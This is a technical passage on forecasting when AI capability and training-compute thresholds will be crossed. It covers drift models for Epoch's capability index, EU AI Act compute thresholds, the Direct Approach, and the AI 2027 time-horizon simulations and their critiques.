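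Because of the cube, the spread of the level becomes much wider over long periods than it would under an unknown but constant drift. It grows as time to the power 1.5, whereas under constant drift it grows at most in proportion to time.

A wandering drift also has no average to return to. If it has no trend of its own, the chance that the threshold has not been crossed after t years falls only as t^(−1/4). The drift's returns to zero divide the path into segments, and over each segment the level is as likely to fall as to rise. The number of segments in t years grows roughly as √t, and the chance that the sum of n independent, symmetric changes stays below a fixed level is proportional to 1/√n. Substituting √t for n gives t^(−1/4). A high initial drift lowers the whole tail but does not change the power. The chance halves when the wait becomes 16 times as long, compared with four times for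 a random walk whose drift is fixed at zero. The mean wait is infinite, although every path eventually crosses the threshold.

The table compares the treatments by the standard deviation of the level around its forecast. All start at 15 points a year with σ = 3. The random-break row uses the rate and distribution above, and the last two rows use η = 5, roughly what the 2024 change implies.

| Treatment of the drift | After 1 year (points) | After 4 years | After 10 years | Right tail |
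|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and known | 3.0 | 6 | 9 | exponential |
| One past break, new drift estimated | 3.6 | 10 | 22 | depends on the chance of near-zero drift |
| Random future breaks | 3.5 | 13 | 38 | exponential, limited by how long stalls last |
| Reverts to a mean of 15 | 3.9 | 14 | 28 | exponential |
| Wanders without limit | 4.2 | 24 | 92 | power law, t^(−1/4) |

The choice of drift model hardly matters for a threshold less than a year away. Dividing the spread of the level by the drift gives the approximate spread of the crossing date. For a threshold of 180, this is 2.2 months with constant drift and 2.9 months if the drift wanders. If the drift is already reverting at the same speed towards 11 points a year, roughly the average since December 2021, the noise-free crossing is delayed by less than three weeks.

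For a threshold 150 points away, the noise-free wait is ten years, and the same calculation gives a spread of about seven and a half months if the drift is constant and six years if it wanders. The four years of data in Epoch's original fit are not enough to determine which is right, because mean reversion and unlimited wandering become clearly distinguishable only after several years.

### Measuring time by research effort

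Suppose each unit of research effort raises the index by the same average amount with the same noise, but developers supply more effort in some years than in others. Progress is then stationary when measured against effort instead of time. Let S(t) be the total effort from now until date t, and let F be the inverse Gaussian formula with effort in place of time. The chance that the index has crossed the threshold by date t is F(S(t)).

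For example, if one unit is a year of effort at the September 2026 pace, the index needs 0.87 units on average to reach 180. If the rate of effort grows steadily by 50% a year, developers supply those units in 0.74 years. If the rate steadily halves each year, they take 1.3 years.

Shrinking effort can also create a chance that the index never crosses a threshold. If the rate of effort halves every year forever, total future effort is 1.44 units, enough to raise the index by about 22 points on average. The index would almost certainly still pass 180, but it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching 200. This requires no stall in the underlying process, because progress per unit of effort stays the same while the effort runs out.

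The change of clock speeds up the drift and the variance by the same factor, so it meets Molini and colleagues' condition for an exact formula. If more effort caused the whole acceleration of 2024, the yearly variance should also have risen by a factor of 1.85 and the standard deviation by a factor of 1.36. A forecaster can check for this increase, but a change that small would be hard to detect with 17 record-setting systems.

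Forecasters also have to measure effort independently of the capability curve. If they choose the measure after seeing the curve, they can turn any rising curve into a straight line, so a good fit proves little. Epoch lists several changes that came at around the same time as reasoning models, including more computing power used to answer questions and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. A measure of effort that could usefully replace calendar time would have to combine these into one quantity whose growth sped up in 2024 by enough to match the index's acceleration. Some of the uncertainty about drift would then become uncertainty about future effort. Lafond and colleagues found only a small gain from a similar substitution.

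### Whether changing growth defeats the forecast

The strongest objection is that the distribution of future drifts is a guess, and that applying a formula to it makes it look more precise than it is. One break in 4.7 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from about one every 190 years to more than one a year. The chance of a break before the index reaches 180 could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 64%. The size of the next break is even harder to estimate, because a single example provides no information about how much sizes vary.

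Epoch also dated the 2024 break using data that ran to December 2025, 20 months after it. This kind of fit can't predict future breaks, only identify past ones. Even a forecaster who knew the old drift exactly would need time to detect the change. The extra 7.1 points a year take almost nine months to reach two standard deviations of accumulated noise if σ is 3, and about two years if σ is 5. If a threshold is ten months away, most of that time could pass before a forecaster can detect the new rate.

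Scores on the index can also change after publication, because Epoch re-estimates all of them when it adds systems or benchmarks. Between the dataset that ended in December 2025 and the one from September 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 140.5 to 143.0, while Gemini 3 Pro, then near the frontier, fell from 154.0 to 153.1. Epoch says it may also revisit the index's two fixed points, so a score of 180 could come to mean a different level of capability. Manifold's rules let the person who settles the market adjust the scores to account for this.

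*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, and that benchmarks are not independent of the systems they test. A shared measurement artefact might therefore explain why growth in both the index and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. Epoch notes that the measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train for them directly. Agreement between the two measures is weak evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up.

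Forecasters can reply that these problems are not specific to first-passage forecasting. Each of the four treatments gives a distribution of crossing dates. Stretching the scale doesn't change the crossing date, as long as the order of the systems stays the same and the threshold moves with the scale. A stretched scale would appear as a changing drift, which the forecaster can account for by widening the distribution. The index's revisions have also been small compared with the growth they would need to explain. When Epoch extended the data back to 2021, the largest change in rank was five places. A simple rescaling of the points would leave the ratio of the two growth rates unchanged.

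This reply works well for a threshold of 180 but badly for distant thresholds. Over one year, all the treatments in the table give similar spreads, and the rate Epoch estimated from data up to December 2025 held for the following six months. Over ten years, the forecast depends on η, κ and the rate of breaks, which the record barely constrains. A forecaster can still draw a distribution, but its tails come mostly from assumptions about these values. Farmer and Lafond found breaks tolerable in hindcasts, but those hindcasts cover only older technologies.

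Supporters of the objection need to show that forecasts fail even when the model allows for changing drift. They could fit such models at past dates, using only the scores published by then, and count how often the crossing fell outside the stated 90% interval. If this happened far more often than one time in ten across many thresholds and measures, then allowing for breaks would not have made the forecasts reliable. The 2024 break is not enough evidence by itself, because a model with random breaks already assigns some probability to such events.

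Anyone defending a model with breaks in the growth rate has to specify in advance how often future breaks will occur and how large they will be, then show that the model's intervals contain the outcomes about as often as claimed. Epoch's comparison of eight curves comes close to this test, but it scored the error in predicted levels, and a forecast of crossing dates should be scored on the whole distribution of dates. Anyone who assigns little probability to very late crossing dates for a distant threshold also needs evidence that slow periods end, drawn from a record several times longer than those periods.

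## Training-compute thresholds of uncertain height

Some forecasts have a known threshold, such as a time horizon of 167 hours or a score of 180 on Epoch's index. A threshold in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, may be known or unknown. If a law sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, the forecaster only has to estimate when models will pass it. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to train an AI that can do a scientist's job, so forecasting when such an AI will arrive requires a probability distribution for the threshold as well as a forecast of compute growth.

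### Passing a legal line

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

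*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists four models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 and none before that year. One was GPT-4, released in March 2023, which Epoch AI estimates used 2.1 × 10^25. A US export framework of January 2025 set a threshold of 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its estimated compute was 4.6 × 10^26, or 22 times GPT-4's, which implies fivefold growth a year.

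If compute had grown smoothly at that rate from GPT-4 onwards, it would have passed 10^26 around March 2024. It actually passed that threshold eleven months later, because the size of the largest training run increases in jumps, and Grok-3 was well above the threshold. This is the overshoot effect described for the inverse Gaussian model.

Even past crossings are hard to date exactly, since many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about half a year of growth if training compute increases fivefold each year.

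The threshold could also move, because the Act lets the Commission amend it as technology changes. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

### Counting the models above a line

The date when a compute threshold is first crossed depends only on the largest training run, but the number of models above the threshold, which determines a regulator's workload, depends on how developers divide their compute among models of all sizes.

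Kumar and Manning forecast the count in four steps:

1. They project the total compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 6.3-fold historical trend and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold, which gets three times the weight.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They draw the largest model's share of training compute at random from between 5% and 50%.
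4. They spread training compute over smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and draw models at random until they have used it up.

In the fourth step, the fraction of compute that goes to models no larger than m times the size of the largest is m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten get 9%, and so on. Each band gets a tenth as much compute as the one above it, but its models are a tenth of the size, so every band contains about the same number of models.

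When the largest model takes a larger share of the industry's training compute, the first model crosses a high threshold sooner, but fewer models follow it. In Kumar and Manning's example, developers use 10^30 operations for training in one year. If the largest model takes half of this, it reaches 5 × 10^29, and each band has room for about five models of typical size. If it takes 5%, it reaches only 5 × 10^28, but each band has room for about 56.

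The table gives the forecast number of models above each line by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Above 10^28 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

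The median for 10^25 is 23 models at the end of 2024 and rises by 22, 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. The equal bands explain this pattern. As the largest model moves further above a fixed threshold, more bands fall between the two, so each year adds more models than the last. The gap widens by about the same number of factors of ten each year, so the yearly additions grow by a roughly constant amount and the total grows more slowly than an exponential.

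A forecaster can also read first-passage dates from the table, because a threshold has been crossed once the count reaches one. At least 95% of the simulated futures have no model above 10^27 by the end of 2025, at least half have one by the end of 2026, and at least 95% have one by the end of 2027.

If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the median count for the end of 2028 would fall from 165 to 81. Kumar and Manning caution that neither figure is the number of models the EU would regulate. Some models are available only outside the EU, and companies that modify an existing model may have duties of their own.

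Epoch AI's forecast starts from the largest training run instead of total compute. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying hardware spending by computing power per dollar and by the length of the run, then estimates the compute of other models from how models have been distributed below the largest since 2010. The median scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but 80 a year later, compared with their 47. By 2030, there are 235 models in the median scenario, 61 in a conservative one and 528 in an aggressive one.

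Both forecasts fitted past data reasonably well. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained every count they checked from 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from those years to build the model. Epoch AI ran a harder test by predicting the number of new models in 2024 from data up to 2022. Across four high thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when they used data only up to 2019.

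Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 and can't rule out another 22. Its list of identified models stops in mid-2025, so it can't be used to check the forecast of 45 for the end of that year. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more models were expected to pass the threshold within months, which is consistent with the forecast of 32 additions in 2026.

The counts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest model, because both forecasts use a database of notable models that omits many smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that the total could be at least four times its projection for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 10^25 falls in that range by 2028, and their intervals don't include this source of error.

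### Estimating the compute a capability needs

To forecast a capability, a forecaster first asks how much training compute it would take with today's algorithms, and expresses the answer as a probability distribution. Let G(x) be the chance that the requirement is at most 10^x operations. The compute available for the largest run in year t is spending S(t) times operations per dollar P(t), and better algorithms make each operation worth E(t) of today's. The chance that compute is sufficient by year t is then:

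chance by t = G(log₁₀ S(t) + log₁₀ P(t) + log₁₀ E(t))

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model bases G on comparisons with living things. The low anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10^24 operations. The high anchor is all the computation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution, around 10^41 operations. Other anchors fall between these and estimate the computation needed to train neural networks that perform about as many operations per second as a brain. Cotra weighted the anchors, combined them into one distribution and compared it with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, was around 2050, which she moved to about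 2040 in 2022.

Critics of biological anchors object that its comparisons between brains and machines are unreliable. Epoch's Direct Approach, published in 2023, avoids these comparisons by estimating the training compute required from the performance of language models. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, describes its central assumption that an AI is as competent as a human at a task if nobody can tell their work apart. Epoch chose the task of writing scientific papers because it considers the automation of science the most likely way for software to transform society.

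The measure of success is how much text a judge must read to be 90% sure that an AI wrote it. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, fitted to over 400 language models, supplies the link to compute. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

loss = E₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

E₀ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Any loss above E₀ reflects a statistical difference between the model's text and human text, and an ideal judge gains that much evidence, on average, from each token (a word or part of a word). Moving from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. The judge therefore needs about 22 tokens if the loss exceeds E₀ by 0.1, and about 220 if it exceeds E₀ by 0.01.

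The length of convincing text grows very slowly with compute. When developers split compute optimally between N and D, the excess loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). With DeepMind's values of 0.34 and 0.28, this exponent is −0.15, so making convincing text ten times longer takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

Turning this into a compute requirement takes two more inputs. One is the length of text that must pass as human, which Epoch sets at roughly one scientific paper. The other is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell AI text from human text. Epoch's 10th and 90th percentile estimates for this multiple are 6.6 and 433. Under DeepMind's scaling law, that range alone spans almost twelve orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch treats the result as an upper bound, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists, or transform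 society in some other way.

Epoch then removes the part of the distribution that earlier training runs have already ruled out and adds its projections. Algorithmic efficiency initially improves 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), a rate measured on computer vision. The model caps spending at a share of world output and limits the gains from algorithms and specialised hardware. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

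Convergence Analysis tested how sensitive these dates were to the inputs. Requiring convincing text ten times as long moved the median from 2033 to 2057. That adds 6.5 orders of magnitude to the compute needed, which would take only about six years if compute grew fivefold and efficiency 2.5-fold each year. The delay is 24 years partly because growth in the model slows as it approaches its limits. Assuming that human judges need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge moved the median to 2076.

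### How the inputs have fared

The scaling law was the first input found to have problems. In April 2024, Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that DeepMind's own formula fitted it badly. The precision DeepMind reported would have required about 600,000 data points, but it probably had around 400. Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into a separate version of Epoch's model, which uses different assumptions. The median forecast moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 operations to 10^34.

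The Direct Approach's rate of algorithmic progress, 2.5-fold a year, has held up better, but only because later estimates are so uncertain. Epoch AI's 2025 report cites a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The report also projects that computing power per dollar will grow about 1.3-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate of 1.4-fold. Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending on the largest cluster, which has grown about threefold a year and is the input most likely to reach a limit.

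The main disagreement is about how much training compute is required, and better data on prices and spending can't resolve it. The Direct Approach extends a law measured on internet text to scientific papers and to far larger models, where the law may not hold. Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model answers questions, and a formula based on training compute leaves out that gain. Epoch presents the Direct Approach as a theoretical framework and advises against relying on its exact dates. That advice seems right, because the median date can move by decades when a forecaster changes one unmeasured input.

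### An example with an unknown threshold

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok-3's, and grows fivefold a year. A capability needs an unknown amount of compute, and the forecaster's best guess is 10^29, which is 200 times the starting level. The wait to that level is:

log 200 / log 5 = 2.30/0.70 = 3.3 years

The forecaster's uncertainty about the compute requirement is a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so this uncertainty alone gives the crossing date a standard deviation of 2/0.70, or about 2.9, years.

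Process noise matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. At one doubling a year, as in the earlier examples, process noise would give the wait a standard deviation of about 0.8 years if the threshold were known to be 10^29. With both sources of uncertainty, the standard deviation is 3.0 years, barely more than with the uncertain threshold alone.

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a capability. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the wait until compute reaches the central estimate of the requirement falls from 3.3 years to 2.1, and the spread in crossing dates falls from 2.9 years to 1.8. A legal threshold counts actual operations, so more efficient algorithms do not cause it to be crossed sooner, and models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

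### When a level is passed without the capability

The bell curve in the example gives a 12.5% chance that the requirement is below 5 × 10^26, the compute already used. If the capability hasn't appeared, the forecaster should remove that part of the curve and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100%. This raises the median wait from 3.3 years to 3.7.

The same calculation applies each time compute passes a higher level. The table assumes that growth stays at fivefold, ignores process noise and algorithmic progress, and treats every failure as conclusive.

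| Compute reached without the capability | Median further wait | Median date, in years from the start | Chance of crossing in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 3.7 years | 3.7 | 10% |
| 10^28 | 2.6 years | 4.4 | 19% |
| 10^29 | 1.9 years | 5.2 | 27% |
| 10^30 | 1.5 years | 6.2 | 36% |

Each time the capability fails to appear, the median date moves later, but the remaining wait until that date still gets shorter. A forecaster who keeps postponing the date may therefore be updating correctly, and can without contradiction give the capability a higher chance of arriving within a year than they gave it a year ago.

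That pattern depends on the shape of the distribution. A bell curve has thin tails, so once compute has passed the centre, the requirement is probably not much further away. If the remaining distance in factors of ten followed an exponential distribution, the median wait would stay the same after every failure. In Davidson's calculation for AGI, the median wait grows after each failure, because the estimated chance of success in the next trial falls.

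A failure may also be inconclusive, because the developer may have trained the model badly or nobody may have found the right way to use it. In the example, once the forecaster has ruled out 5 × 10^26, there is a 21% chance that the requirement is below 10^28. If a model trained with 10^28 operations had a 30% chance of failing to show the capability even if its compute was sufficient, its failure would lower that 21% to 7% instead of zero. The size of the Direct Approach's update similarly depends on how well earlier models were tested.

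### Slower growth and the right tail

If compute grows only twofold a year instead of fivefold, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years instead of 1.4, so the wait for any threshold not yet reached is 2.3 times as long (log 5/log 2). In the example, the wait to 10^29 rises from 3.3 years to 7.6, and the spread in crossing dates due to the uncertain threshold rises from 2.9 years to 6.6.

A later slowdown mainly affects late crossings. The next table gives the year by which the chance of a crossing reaches each percentage, starting from 5 × 10^26 with thresholds up to that level ruled out.

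| Growth in compute | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold throughout | 1.0 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Fivefold up to 10^29, then twofold | 1.0 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| Twofold throughout | 2.3 | 8.7 | 16.7 |

In the middle row, the early crossings happen before the slowdown, so the 10% date doesn't change. The median moves about seven months later and the 90% date five years later. With steady growth, uncertainty about the threshold spreads the early and late dates almost equally around the centre, while a slowdown stretches only the late side.

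The cost of clusters and their demand for electricity both make a slowdown in compute growth plausible. In Epoch AI's median scenario, compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. If that cost then tripled every year, the largest cluster would cost $1.8 trillion in 2032. Training needs about 1 gigawatt of power in 2026 and 50 in 2030. Epoch expects about 100 gigawatts to be available for all AI uses by then. If demand kept growing at the same rate, training alone would need about 350 gigawatts in 2032. Epoch had lowered the cost of the 2030 cluster from $300 billion because the original scenario needed too much power.

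In the scenario, spending grows by only 20% a year after 2030. If computing power per dollar rose 1.3-fold a year and training runs got no longer, compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year. The remaining wait would then be 3.6 times as long as at fivefold growth, so the twofold case is not especially pessimistic.

Such a slowdown has less effect on when a model first crosses a legal threshold if the threshold is close. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and spending on the largest cluster then levels off at $30 billion. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2029 instead of 2028. In the aggressive scenario, where the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, it appears in 2027.

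When the threshold is a capability, algorithmic progress can partly offset a slowdown in compute growth. If efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year, a fall from fivefold to twofold annual growth in compute makes the wait 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.3 times as long without efficiency gains. The offset would be smaller if researchers needed ever more compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, because algorithmic progress would then slow along with compute growth.

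If compute stopped growing at 10^31 and algorithms stopped improving, the capability in the example would have an 18% chance of never appearing. This is the probability that the requirement lies above the final level. It comes from the forecaster's beliefs about very high requirements and cannot be derived from a formula for process noise. Those beliefs are the hardest to test because no training run has come near such levels.

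## The AI Futures Project's simulations

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, an AI system takes over all the coding at a leading AI company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The forecast behind the March 2027 date extends METR's time-horizon trend to a threshold whose value is uncertain, much as the previous section did with training compute. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last.

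*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget would run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

### Thousands of smooth curves

The simpler of the project's two models, the time-horizon model, uses METR's 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. The table gives Eli Lifland's inputs, with a work-year counted as 2,000 hours.

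| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | treated as exact |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 work-years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

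The simulations start from METR's horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, and raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks differ from real ones. Nikola Jurkovic set the requirement at a month and a half.

The program draws a value for each uncertain input from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It then picks the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. The program calculates when the curve reaches the required horizon, adds the time for cost and speed, subtracts the companies' internal lead, and shortens the wait to allow for AI speeding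 up AI research. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the forecast probability of crossing the threshold by a given date is the share of runs that cross it by then.

With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. The most common year was 2026, well before the median, because the late runs were spread over many years.

All of that spread comes from parameter uncertainty. Once the program has drawn its inputs, the horizon follows a smooth curve, with no failed training runs or lucky breakthroughs. Leaving out such random events has little effect on the width of the forecast for a threshold this distant. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon takes 73 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten work-years. Process noise with a standard deviation of one doubling a year would give that wait a standard deviation of about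 11 months, while Lifland's interval for the doubling time alone gives a range of 41 to 147 months.

Leaving out process noise affects what forecasters learn from new data, though. If the horizon grows by two doublings in a year when the forecast was 2.7, forecasters using a model without process noise have to conclude that the doubling time is longer than expected or that the measurements are wrong. With noise of one doubling a year, the shortfall could easily be chance and would be much weaker evidence about the following year.

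The lognormal distribution also limits the right tail. It gives a 10% chance that the doubling time is longer than nine months, a 0.4% chance that it is longer than 18 months and about a one in 40,000 chance that it is longer than 36 months. The probability density at zero drift is therefore zero, so the forecast lacks the 1/t tail that a normally distributed drift produces. The model also includes no chance that the threshold is never crossed, because even its subexponential curves eventually reach every level. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude large catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and major supply disruptions from the model. Lifland's overall forecast, which adjusts for such factors, had a median of 2030 and a 90th percentile after 2050.

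### The superexponential formula

Suppose the first doubling takes T₁ and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before it. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t(n) = T₁ × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

If d is less than 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take only T₁/(1 − d). With d at 0.9, this explosion time is ten times the first doubling. Solving for n gives the horizon at time t, starting from H₀:

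H(t) = H₀ × [1 − (1 − d)t/T₁]^(−ln 2/ln(1/d))

At the explosion time, the bracket falls to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The formula has no meaning after that date. Lifland and Jurkovic use the curve only up to the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

In the running example, with a first doubling of four months, the 3.8 doublings to 167 hours take 15.2 months at a constant pace and 13.2 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The difference is much larger for a distant threshold. Reaching 250,000 hours (125 work-years), the requirement Lifland adopted in a later version of the model, takes about 14.35 doublings. Those take 57 months at a constant pace and 31 months on the superexponential curve. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

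The next table gives the wait in months from a horizon of 15 minutes under both curves and the subexponential one. The figures use Lifland's original inputs and exclude any speed-up from AI research.

| First doubling time | Required horizon | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1 work-month | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| 4.5 months | 10 work-years | 37 | 73 | 168 |
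| 4.5 months | 1,200 work-years | 41 | 104 | 365 |
| 2.5 months | 10 work-years | 21 | 41 | 93 |
| 9 months | 10 work-years | 74 | 147 | 335 |

On the superexponential curve, raising the requirement from one month to 1,200 years adds only 13 months, because the later doublings are quick. Disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs therefore hardly affects the date. The first doubling time still does, because doubling it doubles the time to reach any requirement. On the subexponential curve, the same increase in the requirement adds 25 years.

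A mixture of curves can make the median earlier without shortening the right tail, as the next table shows for the 250,000-hour threshold. The first doubling time has a median of four months and the same relative spread as Lifland's. The waits are again in months.

| Growth curve | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential only | 30 | 57 | 109 |
| Superexponential only | 16 | 31 | 59 |
| Lifland's mixture (45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% subexponential) | 21 | 46 | 110 |

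The mixture gives a median date almost a year earlier than exponential growth alone, but the 90% date is almost the same. Nearly all the fast curves have crossed the threshold by the 90% date, so the late dates depend on the exponential and subexponential runs. For the 167-hour threshold, the mixture changes the median by less than a month.

### Speeding up research, and a mistake in the code

A second source of acceleration is AI's contribution to AI research. In the model, algorithms and computing power each supply half of AI progress, and AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as without AI, compared with about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025.

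The program interpolated the speed multiplier between those two points. Lifland meant it to interpolate only the multiplier's excess over one, so that halfway to a superhuman coder the multiplier would be one plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, or 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of the full multipliers, 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Fixing this error made the median forecast date nine months later.

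These speed-ups made the forecast much earlier. Without them, Lifland's median inputs give a superhuman coder in summer 2028 on the superexponential curve and in summer 2031 on the exponential one. With them, including the mistake, the dates were January 2027 and September 2028. The speed-ups meant that even the "exponential" runs accelerated over time.

In May 2025, Lifland changed the model in response to comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, and the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which delayed the median by about 13 months, was to include diminishing returns to research. Suppose that total research effort to date doubles every year, that each doubling brings the same gain in efficiency, and that AI then makes researchers twice as productive permanently. Efficiency improves twice as fast at first, but total effort soon catches up with the higher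 rate and the pace of improvement returns to its earlier level. The lasting gain is one extra doubling of total effort, or one year's progress, whereas in the April model the faster pace would have continued indefinitely.

Lifland also made the start of superexponential growth random. Growth was superexponential from the beginning in a quarter of the runs. In most of the others, it could become superexponential later, and this was more likely at longer horizons. The 90% date moved from 2039 to 2052.

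Lifland and Jurkovic's second model starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and adds estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps. Lifland's median estimates include 18 months to reach a long enough time horizon, three months to handle large codebases and six months to work without outside feedback. The gap lengths are positively correlated, so a simulation run with one long gap tends to have others. This widens the range of total times, because long and short gaps offset each other less often. Lifland trusted this model more than the first. His original median forecast from it was December 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same model and had a combined median of 2032.

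### Titotal's critique and the choice of curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of both models. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding errors, including the interpolation mistake. Together, the corrections and improvements prompted by titotal and Johnson moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

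Titotal's main objection was that neither the data nor any strong argument supported the superexponential curve. Titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's record, and both matched it closely. By 2030, one had reached an infinite time horizon, while the other was still at a few months. The forecasters agree that the record can't establish whether growth is superexponential. They rely on conceptual arguments, and say they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% probability.

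Their first argument is that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if an AI that is better than human experts at coding tasks of every length is possible with a finite amount of computing power. Such an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task, so its 80% horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

This does not establish when the acceleration starts. The horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before such an AI arrives and then rise much faster, though the authors think a gradual acceleration is more likely. The argument also depends on measuring tasks by how long people take to do them. The authors accept that some tasks may always be too hard for any AI, but an AI only has to be able to do whatever people can do to have an infinite horizon on METR's scale.

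Their second argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with every long task. Titotal doubts that this applies to AI systems, because they learn from vast numbers of examples, and examples of year-long projects are much scarcer than examples of short ones. The objection is strongest for horizons of weeks or months, where the acceleration must begin for the model to predict a much earlier crossing.

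Lifland tried to estimate the acceleration without seeing what his answers implied for the model. When he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, his answers implied a d of about 0.93. When he compared the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years, they implied about 0.7. No single value of d fits both, so the formula accelerates too quickly at short horizons compared with long ones. He chose a median d of 0.92 for the next model. In the running example, reaching a horizon of 250,000 hours takes 54 months if d is 0.99, 35 if it is 0.92 and 24 if it is 0.85. Much of the forecast for a distant threshold therefore comes from intuition, because the value of d mostly does.

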